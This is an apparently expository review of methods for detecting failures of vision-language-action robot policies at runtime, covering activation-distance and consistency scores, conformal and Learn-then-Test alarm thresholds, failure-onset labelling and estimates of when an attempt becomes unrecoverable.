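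The case for reading activations is stronger on timing. The researchers also score how early the alarms come, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the time limit. On X-VLA's physical tasks, the combination averages 0.19 and consistency alone about 0.22, where lower is better. On π0.5, the combination and consistency alone tie. The consistency and distance scores respond to different failures. The consistency score picks up jerky movements, while the distance score does better when the robot keeps repeating the same failing attempt or falls back on a default movement unrelated to the scene.

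Results with actual thresholds are more uneven. The researchers set each threshold from only 20 successful rollouts, so one unusual success could raise it above the scores of nearly all the failures. With π0.5, the distance score caught only 3% of failures on the block task and 1% on the carrot task, but the combination still caught 82% and 89% because of the consistency score. On the T-shaped objects, both scores contributed. Distance caught 53% of failures, consistency 35%, and the combination 66%. Combining the scores can also interrupt more successful rollouts. On the drawer task, the combination interrupted 33% of them, compared with 12% for distance and 25% for consistency.

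Running both scores adds 1 millisecond to a 77-millisecond call to π0.5. STAC and the other sampling methods were too slow to run live, so the researchers computed their scores afterwards from recordings. The two scores can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops halfway or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction, and more computing power wouldn't fix this. Neither score rises when the robot's activations look familiar and its plans agree with each other, which can happen in both cases.

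### Earlier work on single-task policies

The methods behind VLA-FAIL come largely from work on smaller, single-task policies. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores under the name FAIL-Detect. Some scores use the policy's input (image features and the robot's own state), some use the planned movements, and some use both.

Their best score, logpZO, uses a flow-matching network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise. The network tends to turn unfamiliar observations into vectors that are longer than ordinary noise, so the score is the vector's squared length. Ordinary noise in 100 dimensions has a squared length of about 100, give or take 14, so a score of 300 would be a clear sign of an unfamiliar observation. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, logpZO doesn't assume the familiar data form one cloud.

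The tests covered four simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two Franka arms. logpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. Identifying the best score requires recorded failures, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower without them.

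*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents a detector called FIPER that combines two signals. One is the novelty of the policy's image features and robot state, measured with *random network distillation*. This method trains a network on familiar data to reproduce the outputs of another network that has random weights. The gap between their outputs grows on unfamiliar data because the trained network has not learned to match the random one there.

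The other signal is the entropy of the planned movements, which FIPER computes by sampling many chunks at once and sorting the movements into bins. If half of the samples go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large but the entropy is only log 2 = 0.69, because the policy has two clear plans. If the samples spread evenly over eight bins, the entropy is log 8 = 2.08, which suggests the policy has no clear plan.

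FIPER raises an alarm only when its novelty and entropy signals, each summed over a short window, both exceed their thresholds. The tests covered three simulated tasks, with 50 successful rollouts to learn from, and two physical tasks, with 10. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 67% for novelty alone, 74% for entropy alone and 69% for logpZO. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results across these environments, which requires recorded failures.

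With the thresholds that worked best for FIPER, requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successes. Accepting either signal caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successes. VLA-FAIL nevertheless raises an alarm on either of its two scores, because they often catch different failures. FIPER's rule would miss a robot that freezes in an unfamiliar scene with a definite plan to stay still.

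Römer and colleagues left VLA models for future work, but Seligmann and colleagues have since tested parts of the method on π0.5. The entropy score, computed with 32 samples, was 0.95 on the carrot task and 0.31 on the drawer task, where guessing gets 0.28. They also tried two replacements for the Mahalanobis distance on π0.5's last layer. Random network distillation averaged 0.73 and logpZO averaged 0.76, against 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of distance makes little difference. The fixed noise sample matters much more. Random network distillation fell from 0.73 to 0.49 with random noise and activations from all rounds of flow matching.

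### Does unfamiliar mean failing?

All these detectors assume that the robot will fail in unfamiliar situations. *SAFE* rejects this assumption for VLA models. There is little reason to run a single-task policy outside its training conditions, but the purpose of a generalist robot is to follow new instructions, and it succeeds at some of them. A detector that treats every new task as a failure would defeat that purpose.

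The physical tests by Xu and colleagues show how this can happen. They set thresholds from successes in the usual set-up, then changed the scene by starting with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or by using a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Most of the scores did worse, and at times almost every rollout set off the alarm, including the successful ones. The researchers say these successes were often slow and jittery and perhaps ought to count as failures. That may be fair for a robot working close to people, but the alarm would then mean that the task isn't going as smoothly as usual, rather than that it won't get done. Thresholds could instead be set from successes in the changed scene, but then somebody has to record successes in every new scene.

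FIPER's results are more encouraging. Römer and colleagues grouped rollouts by outcome and by whether the scene had been altered. Both of FIPER's signals were lower on average for successes in altered scenes than for failures in normal ones, as a failure detector requires. These averages can hide a lot of overlap, though. In one simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the novelty signal alone had a balanced accuracy of 55%. Its alarms came on average 2% of the way into the rollout, before the robot had done anything wrong, because it was reacting to the altered block.

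The VLA-FAIL experiments are a weaker test of the assumption than they seem. The paper reports that the policies failed mostly in the altered set-ups. When unfamiliar scenes and failures coincide that often, a detector of unfamiliar scenes will also seem good at detecting failures.

None of these three projects tested the case the objection is about, in which a robot attempts a task that its policy never trained on. *SAFE* tested random network distillation and logpZO on tasks unseen by the detector, and both lost accuracy there. But to compare them fairly with trained detectors, *SAFE* had modified both methods to use recorded failures. Each method fitted one model to the successes and another to the failures, and used the difference between them as the score. So the result doesn't show how well a detector trained only on successes would have done.

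Supporters of learning from successes counter that a detector trained on failures may recognise only the kinds it has seen. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a single policy for putting a square on a peg sometimes dropped the square early or late, sometimes failed to pick it up, and sometimes left it on the peg tilted in different directions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that new working conditions can cause failures that no recording covers. Its method also requires no examples of failure. It makes small changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the resulting planned movements disagree.

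The evidence for this second objection is indirect. The SAFE detector's performance dropped sharply on unseen Franka tasks, which could be because those tasks brought new kinds of failure. But the experiment held out tasks, not kinds of failure, so the change of task could explain the drop equally well. In simulation, the same type of detector lost only about three points, which suggests that simulated failures, at least, are similar across tasks.

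A detector can also use unfamiliarity as one of several inputs when predicting failure. The one in *VLA-Scope* feeds its indicators of a changed scene into a classifier trained on recorded outcomes. If the robot copes well with new lighting but badly with a moved camera, the classifier can learn to ignore the lighting, though it needs examples of failure to do so.

### Choosing by the data available

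Learning from successes is the better choice when a robot does a few known tasks in a fairly stable place and its failures are too dangerous or expensive to record. A team with access to the fine-tuning data can compute the distance score without new rollouts and needs the robot only to set the threshold. Teams often lack that access when another company trained the model, but they can use successful rollouts instead, as FIPER does. In either case, the consistency score is worth adding first if the policy's action chunks overlap, because it takes almost no work and did better than the distance score on most of π0.5's physical tasks.

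Having recorded failures of the actual tasks is a reason to use a trained detector, which can also learn that some unfamiliar scenes are harmless. For a robot that regularly gets new instructions, a detector trained on failures from many tasks also seems safer than an unfamiliarity score, although the Franka results suggest it may still perform poorly.

Some teams may be able to use failures recorded by others. Podolinsky and colleagues are releasing activations from 3,180 annotated rollouts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This data will be most useful to teams running the same trained versions of those models, because further training changes the activations.

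A dozen failures are probably too few to train a detector on. A team can still use them to test, before deployment, whether a detector built from successes catches 80% of failures or 3% at its threshold.

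## Setting the alarm threshold

A team with a failure score still has to decide how high the score must be before the robot stops. If the team picks this threshold by eye, it won't know how many successful attempts the alarm will interrupt. *Conformal prediction* uses recorded scores to set a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within a chosen limit, as long as new attempts resemble the recorded ones. This works with any score, even one that predicts failures poorly.

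### The simplest rule

Suppose the team will accept alarms in at most 10% of successful rollouts. It records 19 successful rollouts not used to train the detector and notes the highest failure score in each. The team sets the threshold at the 18th smallest of these 19 scores, and the robot stops as soon as its failure score exceeds that threshold.

This works because adding the highest score from the next successful attempt to the list makes 20 scores. If nothing sets the new attempt apart from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when they are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only in 19th or 20th place, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 2 in 20, or 10%.

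For n successes and a limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the highest scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Podolinsky and colleagues call this rule *max-conformal*. If k is larger than n, there are too few recordings to set a threshold at all. A 10% limit needs at least 9 successes, a 5% limit 19, and a 1% limit 99. With only 20 successes, as in the VLA-FAIL tests, a 5% limit puts the threshold at the highest score on the list.

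The argument requires the rollouts to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 20 is equally probable. A new task breaks this condition, and a moved camera, worn gripper pads or a retrained policy can break it too. So can reusing data. *SAFE* used the same rollouts to choose the detector's settings and to set its thresholds, so its limit isn't strict even on seen tasks.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 19 successes that the team might have recorded, so any one set may give a threshold that is too low. If the rollouts are independent, the true false-positive rate is above 10% for 42% of such sets and above 20% for 8% of them. With more recordings, the true rate varies less from set to set, but it still exceeds 10% for nearly half of them.

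### A threshold that changes during the attempt

A constant threshold works poorly for some scores. If the score is a running sum, like the one from SAFE's MLP, the threshold must be higher than the final scores of most long successful attempts, so a sudden rise early in an attempt may never reach it.

SAFE's time-varying threshold is a *functional conformal band*. Xu and colleagues describe how to build one. They divide the recorded successes into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ_t at each time t and a width w_t, which is large at times when successful scores usually vary a lot. For each rollout j in the second group, they find its largest deviation above the average, measured in widths:

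D_j = max_t (s_t − μ_t) / w_t.

They then choose h so that a share 1 − α of these deviations fall below it, and set the threshold at time t to μ_t + h·w_t.

Suppose h is 1.5. If successful scores average 0.5 at the fifth call with a width of 0.2, the threshold there is 0.8. If they average 1.4 at the fifteenth call with a width of 0.4, the threshold there is 2.0. A score of 1.0 therefore stops the robot at the fifth call but not at the fifteenth.

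The guarantee comes from the same ranking argument as before. A rollout stays under the band at every step if and only if its largest deviation is at most h, so each rollout can be ranked by that single number.

Xu and colleagues applied the band to STAC, which normally uses a constant threshold. In a simulated task of putting a square nut on a rod, the constant threshold took 352 steps on average to raise an alarm, although a successful attempt lasted only 151. The band cut the delay to 119 steps. Alarms came sooner in all eight simulated settings, but a weighted average of the true-positive rate and the share of successful attempts that triggered no alarm improved in only five. In a task with a drinks can and a bumped camera, this weighted average fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

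Splitting the successes also leaves fewer for each purpose. On the physical robot, Xu and colleagues chose a 5% limit, which requires at least 19 successes for calculating h. They had only 12 to 23, and most configurations had fewer than 19. With 13 successes, the lowest limit the ranking argument can guarantee is 1 in 14, or about 7%.

Neither max-conformal nor the band limits the number of missed failures, because both are calibrated only on successful attempts. A conformal threshold would also hold false alarms to 10% for a detector that ignored the robot and drew one random number per attempt, but that detector would catch only 10% of failures.

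On unseen tasks, even the false-positive limit is not guaranteed. SAFE calibrated the band on seen tasks and applied it to unseen ones. The share of successful runs that raised no alarm stayed close to 1 − α on two of the five benchmarks and fell below it on the other three. None of the competing scores stayed within the limit on all five either.

### Limiting missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues wanted their detector, VLA-TuG, to meet two targets together: a false-positive rate of at most α and an early true-positive rate of at least β. They use a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for choosing any setting of a trained model. The method treats each candidate threshold as guilty until proven innocent. It starts from the assumption that the threshold misses a target, and accepts the threshold only if the recorded rollouts would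 be very unlikely under that assumption. The resulting guarantee for a threshold h is

P(FPR(h) ≤ α and TPR_early(h) ≥ β for every accepted h) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the accepted risk that the recordings yield at least one threshold that misses a target. Podolinsky and colleagues set δ at 10%, so with Learn-then-Test, at least 90% of possible sets of recordings yield only thresholds that meet both targets. This guarantee is stronger than the conformal one, which holds only on average over possible recordings.

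Suppose a team has 80 successes and 100 failures, about as many as in these experiments, and wants to certify a false-positive rate of at most α = 20% and an early detection rate of at least β = 35%. If a threshold's true false-positive rate were 20%, about 16 of the 80 successes would set off the alarm. The probability of six or fewer false alarms would be 0.0018, and the probability of seven or fewer would be 0.0053. Podolinsky and colleagues' cut-off is 0.0025, so the team can accept at most six false alarms, or 7.5% of the successes. If the true early detection rate were 35%, the probability of catching at least 50 of the 100 failures in time would be 0.0015, and the probability of catching at least 49 would be 0.0027. The threshold therefore has to catch at least 50% of the failures in time.

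The cut-off is strict because the method tests many thresholds, and one of them could pass by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues used a grid of 181 thresholds. Dividing the 10% risk equally among them would give a cut-off of 0.00055. Instead, they start at 40 places on the grid and move upwards from each, stopping at the first threshold that doesn't pass. Each walk can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, so the risk has to be divided among 40 walks rather than 181 tests. From the accepted thresholds, they choose the one that catches the most failures in time. They can use the same recordings for this choice because the guarantee covers all the accepted thresholds at once.

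If no threshold passes, the method abstains. Podolinsky and colleagues take this as a sign, before deployment, that the model can't support the requested rates. The cause could also be too few recordings. On their physical robot, each run had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration. With 14 successes and the same cut-off, even a threshold with no false alarms couldn't certify a limit below about 35%.

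### What happened in 14 runs

Podolinsky and colleagues compared the methods on GR00T N1.7 in LIBERO-X, a variant of LIBERO with graded changes to the tasks and scenes. They did 14 runs, splitting the tasks differently into seen and unseen, and tried seven false-positive limits in each run. For each limit, they report the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs.

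The last three columns give the share of runs in which the false-positive limit held on unseen tasks, counting only certified runs for Learn-then-Test.

| False-positive limit | Early-detection target | Certified runs | Learn-then-Test | Max-conformal | SAFE's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
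| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

At a 10% limit, Learn-then-Test abstained every time, which is unsurprising because it would allow at most one false alarm in 80 successes. At the other limits it abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. Whenever it certified a pair of targets, both held on new attempts at the seen tasks.

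Max-conformal thresholds kept the average false-positive rate on seen tasks within the chosen limit, as intended. Across the 14 runs, the mean rate was 9.3% for the 10% limit, 19.2% for the 20% limit and 46.1% for the 50% limit. Only 57–71% of individual runs met the limit, which Podolinsky and colleagues describe as a false sense of safety. An average guarantee allows roughly this result, but a team that calibrates only once may want a stronger guarantee.

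On unseen tasks, certified runs stayed within the false-positive limit 40–86% of the time and met the early-detection target 57–90% of the time. For false-positive limits of 15% and above, max-conformal thresholds met the limit in at most 21% of runs. None of the methods has a guarantee on unseen tasks, because rollouts of new tasks aren't exchangeable with the recorded ones. The percentages are also based on little data. The 86% is six of seven runs, and some of the runs share the same unseen tasks.

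The comparison favors Learn-then-Test in two ways. It leaves out the runs in which the method abstained, which may well be the harder ones. Learn-then-Test also has a large safety margin. With a 20% false-positive limit, its thresholds interrupted 15.5% of successes on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. Max-conformal thresholds with a 10% limit had nearly the same results, 15.6% and 35.3%. Much of the advantage under shift therefore seems to come from a stricter threshold, which a team could also get by setting max-conformal's limit to half the false-positive rate it can tolerate. Max-conformal still can't certify a detection rate, and it doesn't abstain when the score is too poor to be useful.

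### How often an alarm is right

The false-positive rate describes only successful attempts, so an operator can't use it alone to judge how likely an alarm is to be right. That likelihood also depends on how often the robot fails. *SAFE* says that a score outside the band lets one declare a failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α", but setting α to 10% doesn't guarantee that nine alarms in ten are right.

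Let π be the share of attempts that fail. Out of all attempts, a share πβ fail and set off the alarm, if the detector catches a share β of failures. A further share (1 − π)α succeed and set it off anyway. The probability that an alarm is right is the first share divided by the sum of both:

P(failure | alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

If the detection rate is guaranteed to be at least β and the false-positive rate at most α, the formula gives a lower bound, because a higher detection rate or a lower false-positive rate can only increase the result. Max-conformal and the band can't give this bound because β is unknown for both.

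A hypothetical detector catches 70% of failures and interrupts 10% of successes. These rates are only illustrative because Learn-then-Test did not certify any threshold at a 10% limit. In 1,000 attempts, the detector would produce the following alarms.

| Failed attempts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
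| 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Its alarms become less trustworthy only because the robot has become more reliable.

Test sets for failure detectors usually contain many failures, so a larger share of alarms are correct there than would be on a robot that rarely fails. Half of SAFE's Franka recordings were failures by design, and GR00T N1.7 failed in 58% of the LIBERO-X rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58–71% of alarms would be correct in their certified runs, depending on the targets. The 71% figure is for a 20% limit on the false-alarm rate and a 35% detection target. With the same targets, the guaranteed share falls to 16% for a robot that fails in 10% of its attempts and to about 3% for one that fails in 2%.

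The failure rate can also change after deployment. In the LIBERO-X runs, the calculated minimum held every time on seen tasks but in 70–100% of certified runs on unseen tasks, partly because some of the new tasks had different failure rates. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest updating π with a moving average as attempts come in, but someone would have to keep recording which attempts failed.

A detector needs a much lower false-positive limit on a reliable robot than on an unreliable one. If the robot fails in 2% of attempts and the detector catches 70% of failures, the false-positive rate must be as low as 1.4% for half of the alarms to be correct. Recording enough successes to set such a limit is feasible. Max-conformal needs 69 successes, and Learn-then-Test, with the cut-off used here, needs about 420 with no false alarms. Certifying the 70% detection rate is harder because it takes at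 least 17 failures, all caught in time, and the robot would need about 850 attempts to produce that many.

A stricter threshold also misses more failures. The strictest limit that Learn-then-Test could certify was 15%. At that limit, VLA-TuG interrupted 5.3% of successes on seen tasks and caught 39% of failures in time. If a robot fails in 2% of attempts, roughly 13% of alarms would be correct at those rates, counting only the timely ones.

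The value of such an alarm depends on what happens when it goes off. In the last row of the table, the robot stops needlessly seven times for each failure caught. That may be worthwhile if the robot only pauses for two seconds and looks again. But if someone has to walk across a warehouse each time, they will probably switch the alarm off, unless the failures it catches are dangerous.

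## Checking that the alarm comes in time to act

A correct alarm is useful only if it leaves time to respond. AUROC over whole rollouts doesn't measure whether an alarm came in time, and it can be high even for a detector that has learned only how long the robot has been working.

### How elapsed time inflates the AUROC

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests whether a policy's disagreement across reworded instructions predicts failure. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the simulator's shorter suites, the number of calls to the network was enough to predict failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Successful attempts took a median of 13 calls and failed ones 28, because a failing robot keeps going until the time limit.

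A detector can benefit from failed rollouts being longer even if it isn't given the elapsed time. The MLP in *SAFE* adds up its outputs, so if it produced 0.1 at every call regardless of what the robot did, its score would reach 1.3 in a typical success and 2.8 in a typical failure. Scores that don't accumulate have a milder version of the problem, because the alarm depends on the highest score in the rollout and a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high one. Suppose a detector outputs a random number at every call. Over a success of 13 calls and a failure of 28, it produces 41 numbers, each equally likely to be the largest. The largest is in the failed rollout with probability 28/41, so this random detector has an AUROC of 0.68.

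In SAFE, the SimplerEnv and Franka rollouts ran for the task's full time even after a success, so their length did not reveal the outcome. The SAFE researchers cut the LIBERO rollouts to equal length, which hides failures that happen late. Ahmed and colleagues scored their monitors on only the opening frames of two RoboTwin tasks, where the length of an attempt gives no information. In one task, two arms lift a pot, and 58 of the 91 failures came after both arms had grasped it, later than the scored frames. The AUROC for this task was 0.58 to 0.60. In the other task, the failing arm never reached the bell it was meant to press, and the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.72.

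*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses a method from survival analysis that also works for late warnings. At call 15, for example, it compares only the rollouts still running, using their scores up to that point. These rollouts have all lasted equally long, so length can't separate them. But the method needs plenty of data. The standard LIBERO-Spatial test had only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, and with length controlled, every confidence interval included 0.5. The paper treats this result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the signals are useless.

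Another check is to compare the detector with a timer. Ahmed and colleagues tried a timer that raises the alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. It went off 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for their monitor. The monitor must therefore respond to something besides elapsed time, although its alarms tend to come after the failure has begun. Part of the delay is deliberate, because the alarm goes off only after the monitor's score has stayed above the threshold for three frames.

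Even without the length problem, a whole-rollout AUROC can mostly measure how well a detector recognises a robot that has already failed. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulated OpenVLA rollouts, 64–66% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. On their physical robot, only 9–14% did, because an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after the failure began. For π0.5, a monitor on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.988 in simulation but 0.74 and 0.61 on the two physical tasks. The researchers attribute the drop to the short recordings. Small samples might also explain it, since the physical tests had only 19 and 22 attempts, but the researchers report that OpenVLA's monitor still did well with equally few.

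### Deciding when a failure begins

The early true-positive rate counts only the alarms that come at or before the failure onset. Suppose four attempts fail, each with its onset at call 20. In three of them, the first alarms come at calls 12, 20 and 26, and the fourth has no alarm. The ordinary true-positive rate is 75%, but the early rate is 50%.

To check whether an alarm comes in time, someone has to decide when each failure began. This is fairly clear when an object breaks, but the annotators for *SAFE* also saw robots that froze and might have recovered, and robots that kept missing the same grasp until time ran out. The researchers asked them to mark the moment when they would take over, which in practice was a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after a few missed grasps. If the robot was doing well but ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout, so any alarm in such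 a rollout would count as early.

Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that can analyse video, for this job. Gemini first estimates the onset from the whole rollout, then picks a single frame from a slowed-down clip around that time. Labelling costs about one cent per failed rollout.

To see how much the exact frame matters, they moved every onset up to two seconds later and scored the detectors again. The score is the area under the curve of the early true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, up to a false-positive rate of 40%. It is scaled so that a perfect detector gets 100 and a detector whose two rates are always equal gets 20. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the two-second shift raised VLA-TuG's score by 2.1 to 2.4 points and that of SAFE's LSTM by 3.5 to 4.0, but VLA-TuG kept its rank. On the physical robot, VLA-TuG had led by less than a point, and a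 one-second shift put SAFE's LSTM ahead.

Ahmed and colleagues compute the onset as either the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached the first stage that the failed attempt never reaches, whichever is earlier. The second part of this rule is a timer. If a robot never grasps the bowl, an alarm set for the step by which 90% of successful attempts had grasped it would go off exactly at the onset. The whole-task timer was therefore an easy baseline to beat. A timer for each stage would be harder to beat, but it would need a way to tell which stage the robot had reached.

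A very early alarm isn't always better. With one threshold, SAFE's MLP predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first timestep, when the arm had barely moved. The detector may have recognised a difficult starting position, or it may have learned which tasks usually fail. Ahmed and colleagues found that only 7–21% of the alarms from one version of their monitor on OpenVLA came before the onset of failure. They consider this a good sign because it suggests that the monitor responds to the failure rather than to differences between starting scenes. Podolinsky and colleagues' measure would count alarms after the onset as misses.

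### Training on the steps before the mistake

VLA-TuG, the probe that Podolinsky and colleagues built for early warning, has an LSTM the same size as SAFE's, followed by three small networks. The first outputs the failure score. The second predicts which of ten kinds of failure will occur, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. The third learns to match a short description of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". Removing the second and third networks made no consistent difference to detection.

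The more important choice is how to label the steps of a failed rollout. The researchers compared four labellings, all of which assign 0 to every step of a successful rollout. Suppose a failed rollout has 30 calls, 0.4 seconds apart, with the onset at call 15. Two of the labellings use a window covering the 2.4 seconds (six calls) before the onset.

| Labelling | Labelled 0 | Labelled 1 | Left out of training |
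|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | – | 1–15 | 16–30 |
| Onset | 1–8 | 9–15 | 16–30 |
| Post-onset | 1–8 | 9–30 | – |
| Trajectory | – | 1–30 | – |

SAFE uses trajectory labelling. Podolinsky and colleagues chose pre-onset labelling for VLA-TuG because they want it to recognise attempts that are about to fail. They leave out the steps after onset instead of labelling them 0 (success), because the robot has visibly failed by then.

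They trained the same probe on each set of labels. The table gives the area under the early-detection curve, averaged over the three kinds of task split in LIBERO-X and over the two policies in LIBERO-10.

| Labelling | LIBERO-X, seen tasks | LIBERO-X, unseen tasks | LIBERO-10, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 68 | 42 | 48 |
| Onset | 48 | 34 | 42 |
| Post-onset | 28 | 24 | 46 |
| Trajectory | 50 | 30 | 48 |

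On LIBERO-X, leaving out the steps after the mistake improves results by 18 points on seen tasks and 12 on unseen ones. These figures compare the pre-onset and trajectory labellings, which differ only in those steps. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the differences between labellings are smaller than the variation between splits.

The results are weaker evidence that the probe detects an approaching mistake. The onset labelling does worse than the pre-onset labelling in every column, though it should do well if the probe relies on cues in the last few seconds before a mistake, since those are the seconds it marks. One likely reason is that the onset labelling trains the probe to keep its score low until shortly before the mistake, while the measure gives full credit for an alarm at the first call. The pre-onset labelling fits the measure better because it labels a failed rollout as failing from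 the start. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the probe recognising tasks and scenes that tend to end in failure.

Ahmed and colleagues do the opposite and leave out everything before the onset, because the policy may still be behaving as it does in a successful attempt. This suits a monitor that should confirm failures quickly with few false alarms. According to Podolinsky and colleagues, the detector in *FailureSpot* (2026) first learns from rough labels computed from the robot's movements, then from exact failure times marked in the 15% of rollouts where it is least certain. Their own version of the detector had a smaller early-detection area than SAFE's LSTM in four of five simulated settings with unseen tasks.

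### Finding the point of no return

An attempt doesn't always become unrecoverable at the failure onset. A robot can drop a can and pick it up again, while one that moves smoothly towards the wrong cup may have lost any chance of success long before anyone notices. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) therefore estimated when each failed attempt became unrecoverable.

They ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, with a limit of 520 steps per rollout, and saved the simulator's full state along the way. The policy succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 rollouts. They held back 95 rollouts for testing, 51 of which were failures.

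The predictor uses the network's first-layer activations, averaged over the image tokens. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, turns each average into 2,048 numbers, of which at most 64 are nonzero. The researchers average these sparse features over the last 40 steps and train a separate logistic regression for each timestep to predict how the rollout will end. For comparison, they do the same with the raw activations.

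Next, they restored the saved state at a chosen step of each failed rollout and let OpenVLA continue four times for the remaining steps. OpenVLA uses only the current image and the instruction, so the saved state is all it needs. In the original rollouts it always chose the most probable action word, which would have led to the same failure every time. For the restarts, they sampled its action words according to their probabilities. The estimated *recoverability* is the share of the four continuations that succeed.

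They restarted the 51 failures from 838 points in total, placed around the predictor's alarms and sudden rises in its score. The point of no return is the earliest restart point from which recoverability stays at or below 0.1. With four continuations per point, this means that none succeeds from that point or any later one. For instance, if the restarts at steps 180, 220, 260, 300 and 340 succeed 3, 1, 2, 0 and 0 times, the point of no return is step 300.

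For the main test, the researchers used the 25 failures with a clear point of no return before step 420. They compared moments when these failures were still recoverable with matching times in successful rollouts. The AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) for the sparse features and 0.65 (0.57 to 0.74) for the raw activations. Both are better than chance, but the intervals overlap too much to show that the sparse features are better.

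Rogers and colleagues also report what happens at three alarm thresholds.

| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations run at 20 steps per second, so the median warning ranges from 9.5 seconds at the lowest threshold to 3.5 seconds at the highest. That is enough time to stop an arm and probably enough for a nearby person to step in. But a threshold low enough to catch most failures in time also interrupts nearly two-thirds of the successes. Raising it to reduce false alarms to 14% means that two in three failures are not caught in time.

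Sudden jumps in the failure score gave no useful warning, because 83% of them came after recoverability had fallen to 0.1 or below. Recoverability dropped no more at the earlier jumps than at other moments. The gradual rise in the score was more informative.

The point of no return is a rough estimate. If each continuation from a restart point had a 25% chance of success, all four would still fail 32% of the time. Restarts late in a rollout also fail because time runs out. Only 0.2% succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with 18–23% with 200 steps left, so the researchers excluded points after step 420. Random token sampling also changes the result. In one rollout, the robot got stuck against the roof of a microwave under the original policy but shook free in some continuations, which made the estimated point of no return later. When the robot was carrying something, it dropped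 it more often in the continuations than under the original policy, which lowers the estimate of recoverability.

The estimate also applies only to OpenVLA. A person could pick up a can that OpenVLA would no longer manage to pick up. A warning after OpenVLA's point of no return may therefore still be in time if the alarm calls a person, but it is too late if the robot can only pause and try again with the same policy.

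### Whether the policy "knows" it will fail

The prediction comes from the first of the 32 layers in OpenVLA's language model, before most of the computation that produces the movement. At that depth, the vectors at the image positions are still close to what the image encoders produced. A probe reading them may therefore learn what the scene looks like without detecting any internal estimate of whether the policy will succeed.

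A detector could get a similar result just by recognising the task. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Based on the success rates that Rogers and colleagues report, a detector that ignored everything the robot did and scored each rollout by its task's overall failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. This is almost the same as the 0.71 for the sparse features, although that figure comes from a smaller set of rollouts, which may have a different mix of tasks. The predictor was trained on rollouts of all ten tasks, so it could have learned which ones usually fail.

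Two other results are ambiguous evidence that the predictor tracks how an attempt is going. Its failure score rises as recoverability falls, but some of that rise would occur anyway, because successful rollouts end and failures make up a growing share of those still running. The AUROC also rises, from 0.68 in the first 80 steps to 0.75 in steps 240 to 319. This could be because the predictor detects something going wrong, or because the mix of tasks still running has changed.

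Deeper layers may contain more about the movement the policy is preparing. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on OpenVLA's layer 16 to pick out the steps shortly before a failure. Blocking part of the camera's view had reduced the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed rollouts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for disagreement among actions, which is no better than guessing. But the training and test rollouts shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. On failures caused by a shaking camera, the same probe scored 0.689. In a separate check with an unobstructed camera, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout. Mahato and Ren say they have shown only that the steps can be told apart afterwards, not that the probe predicts failures in new rollouts.

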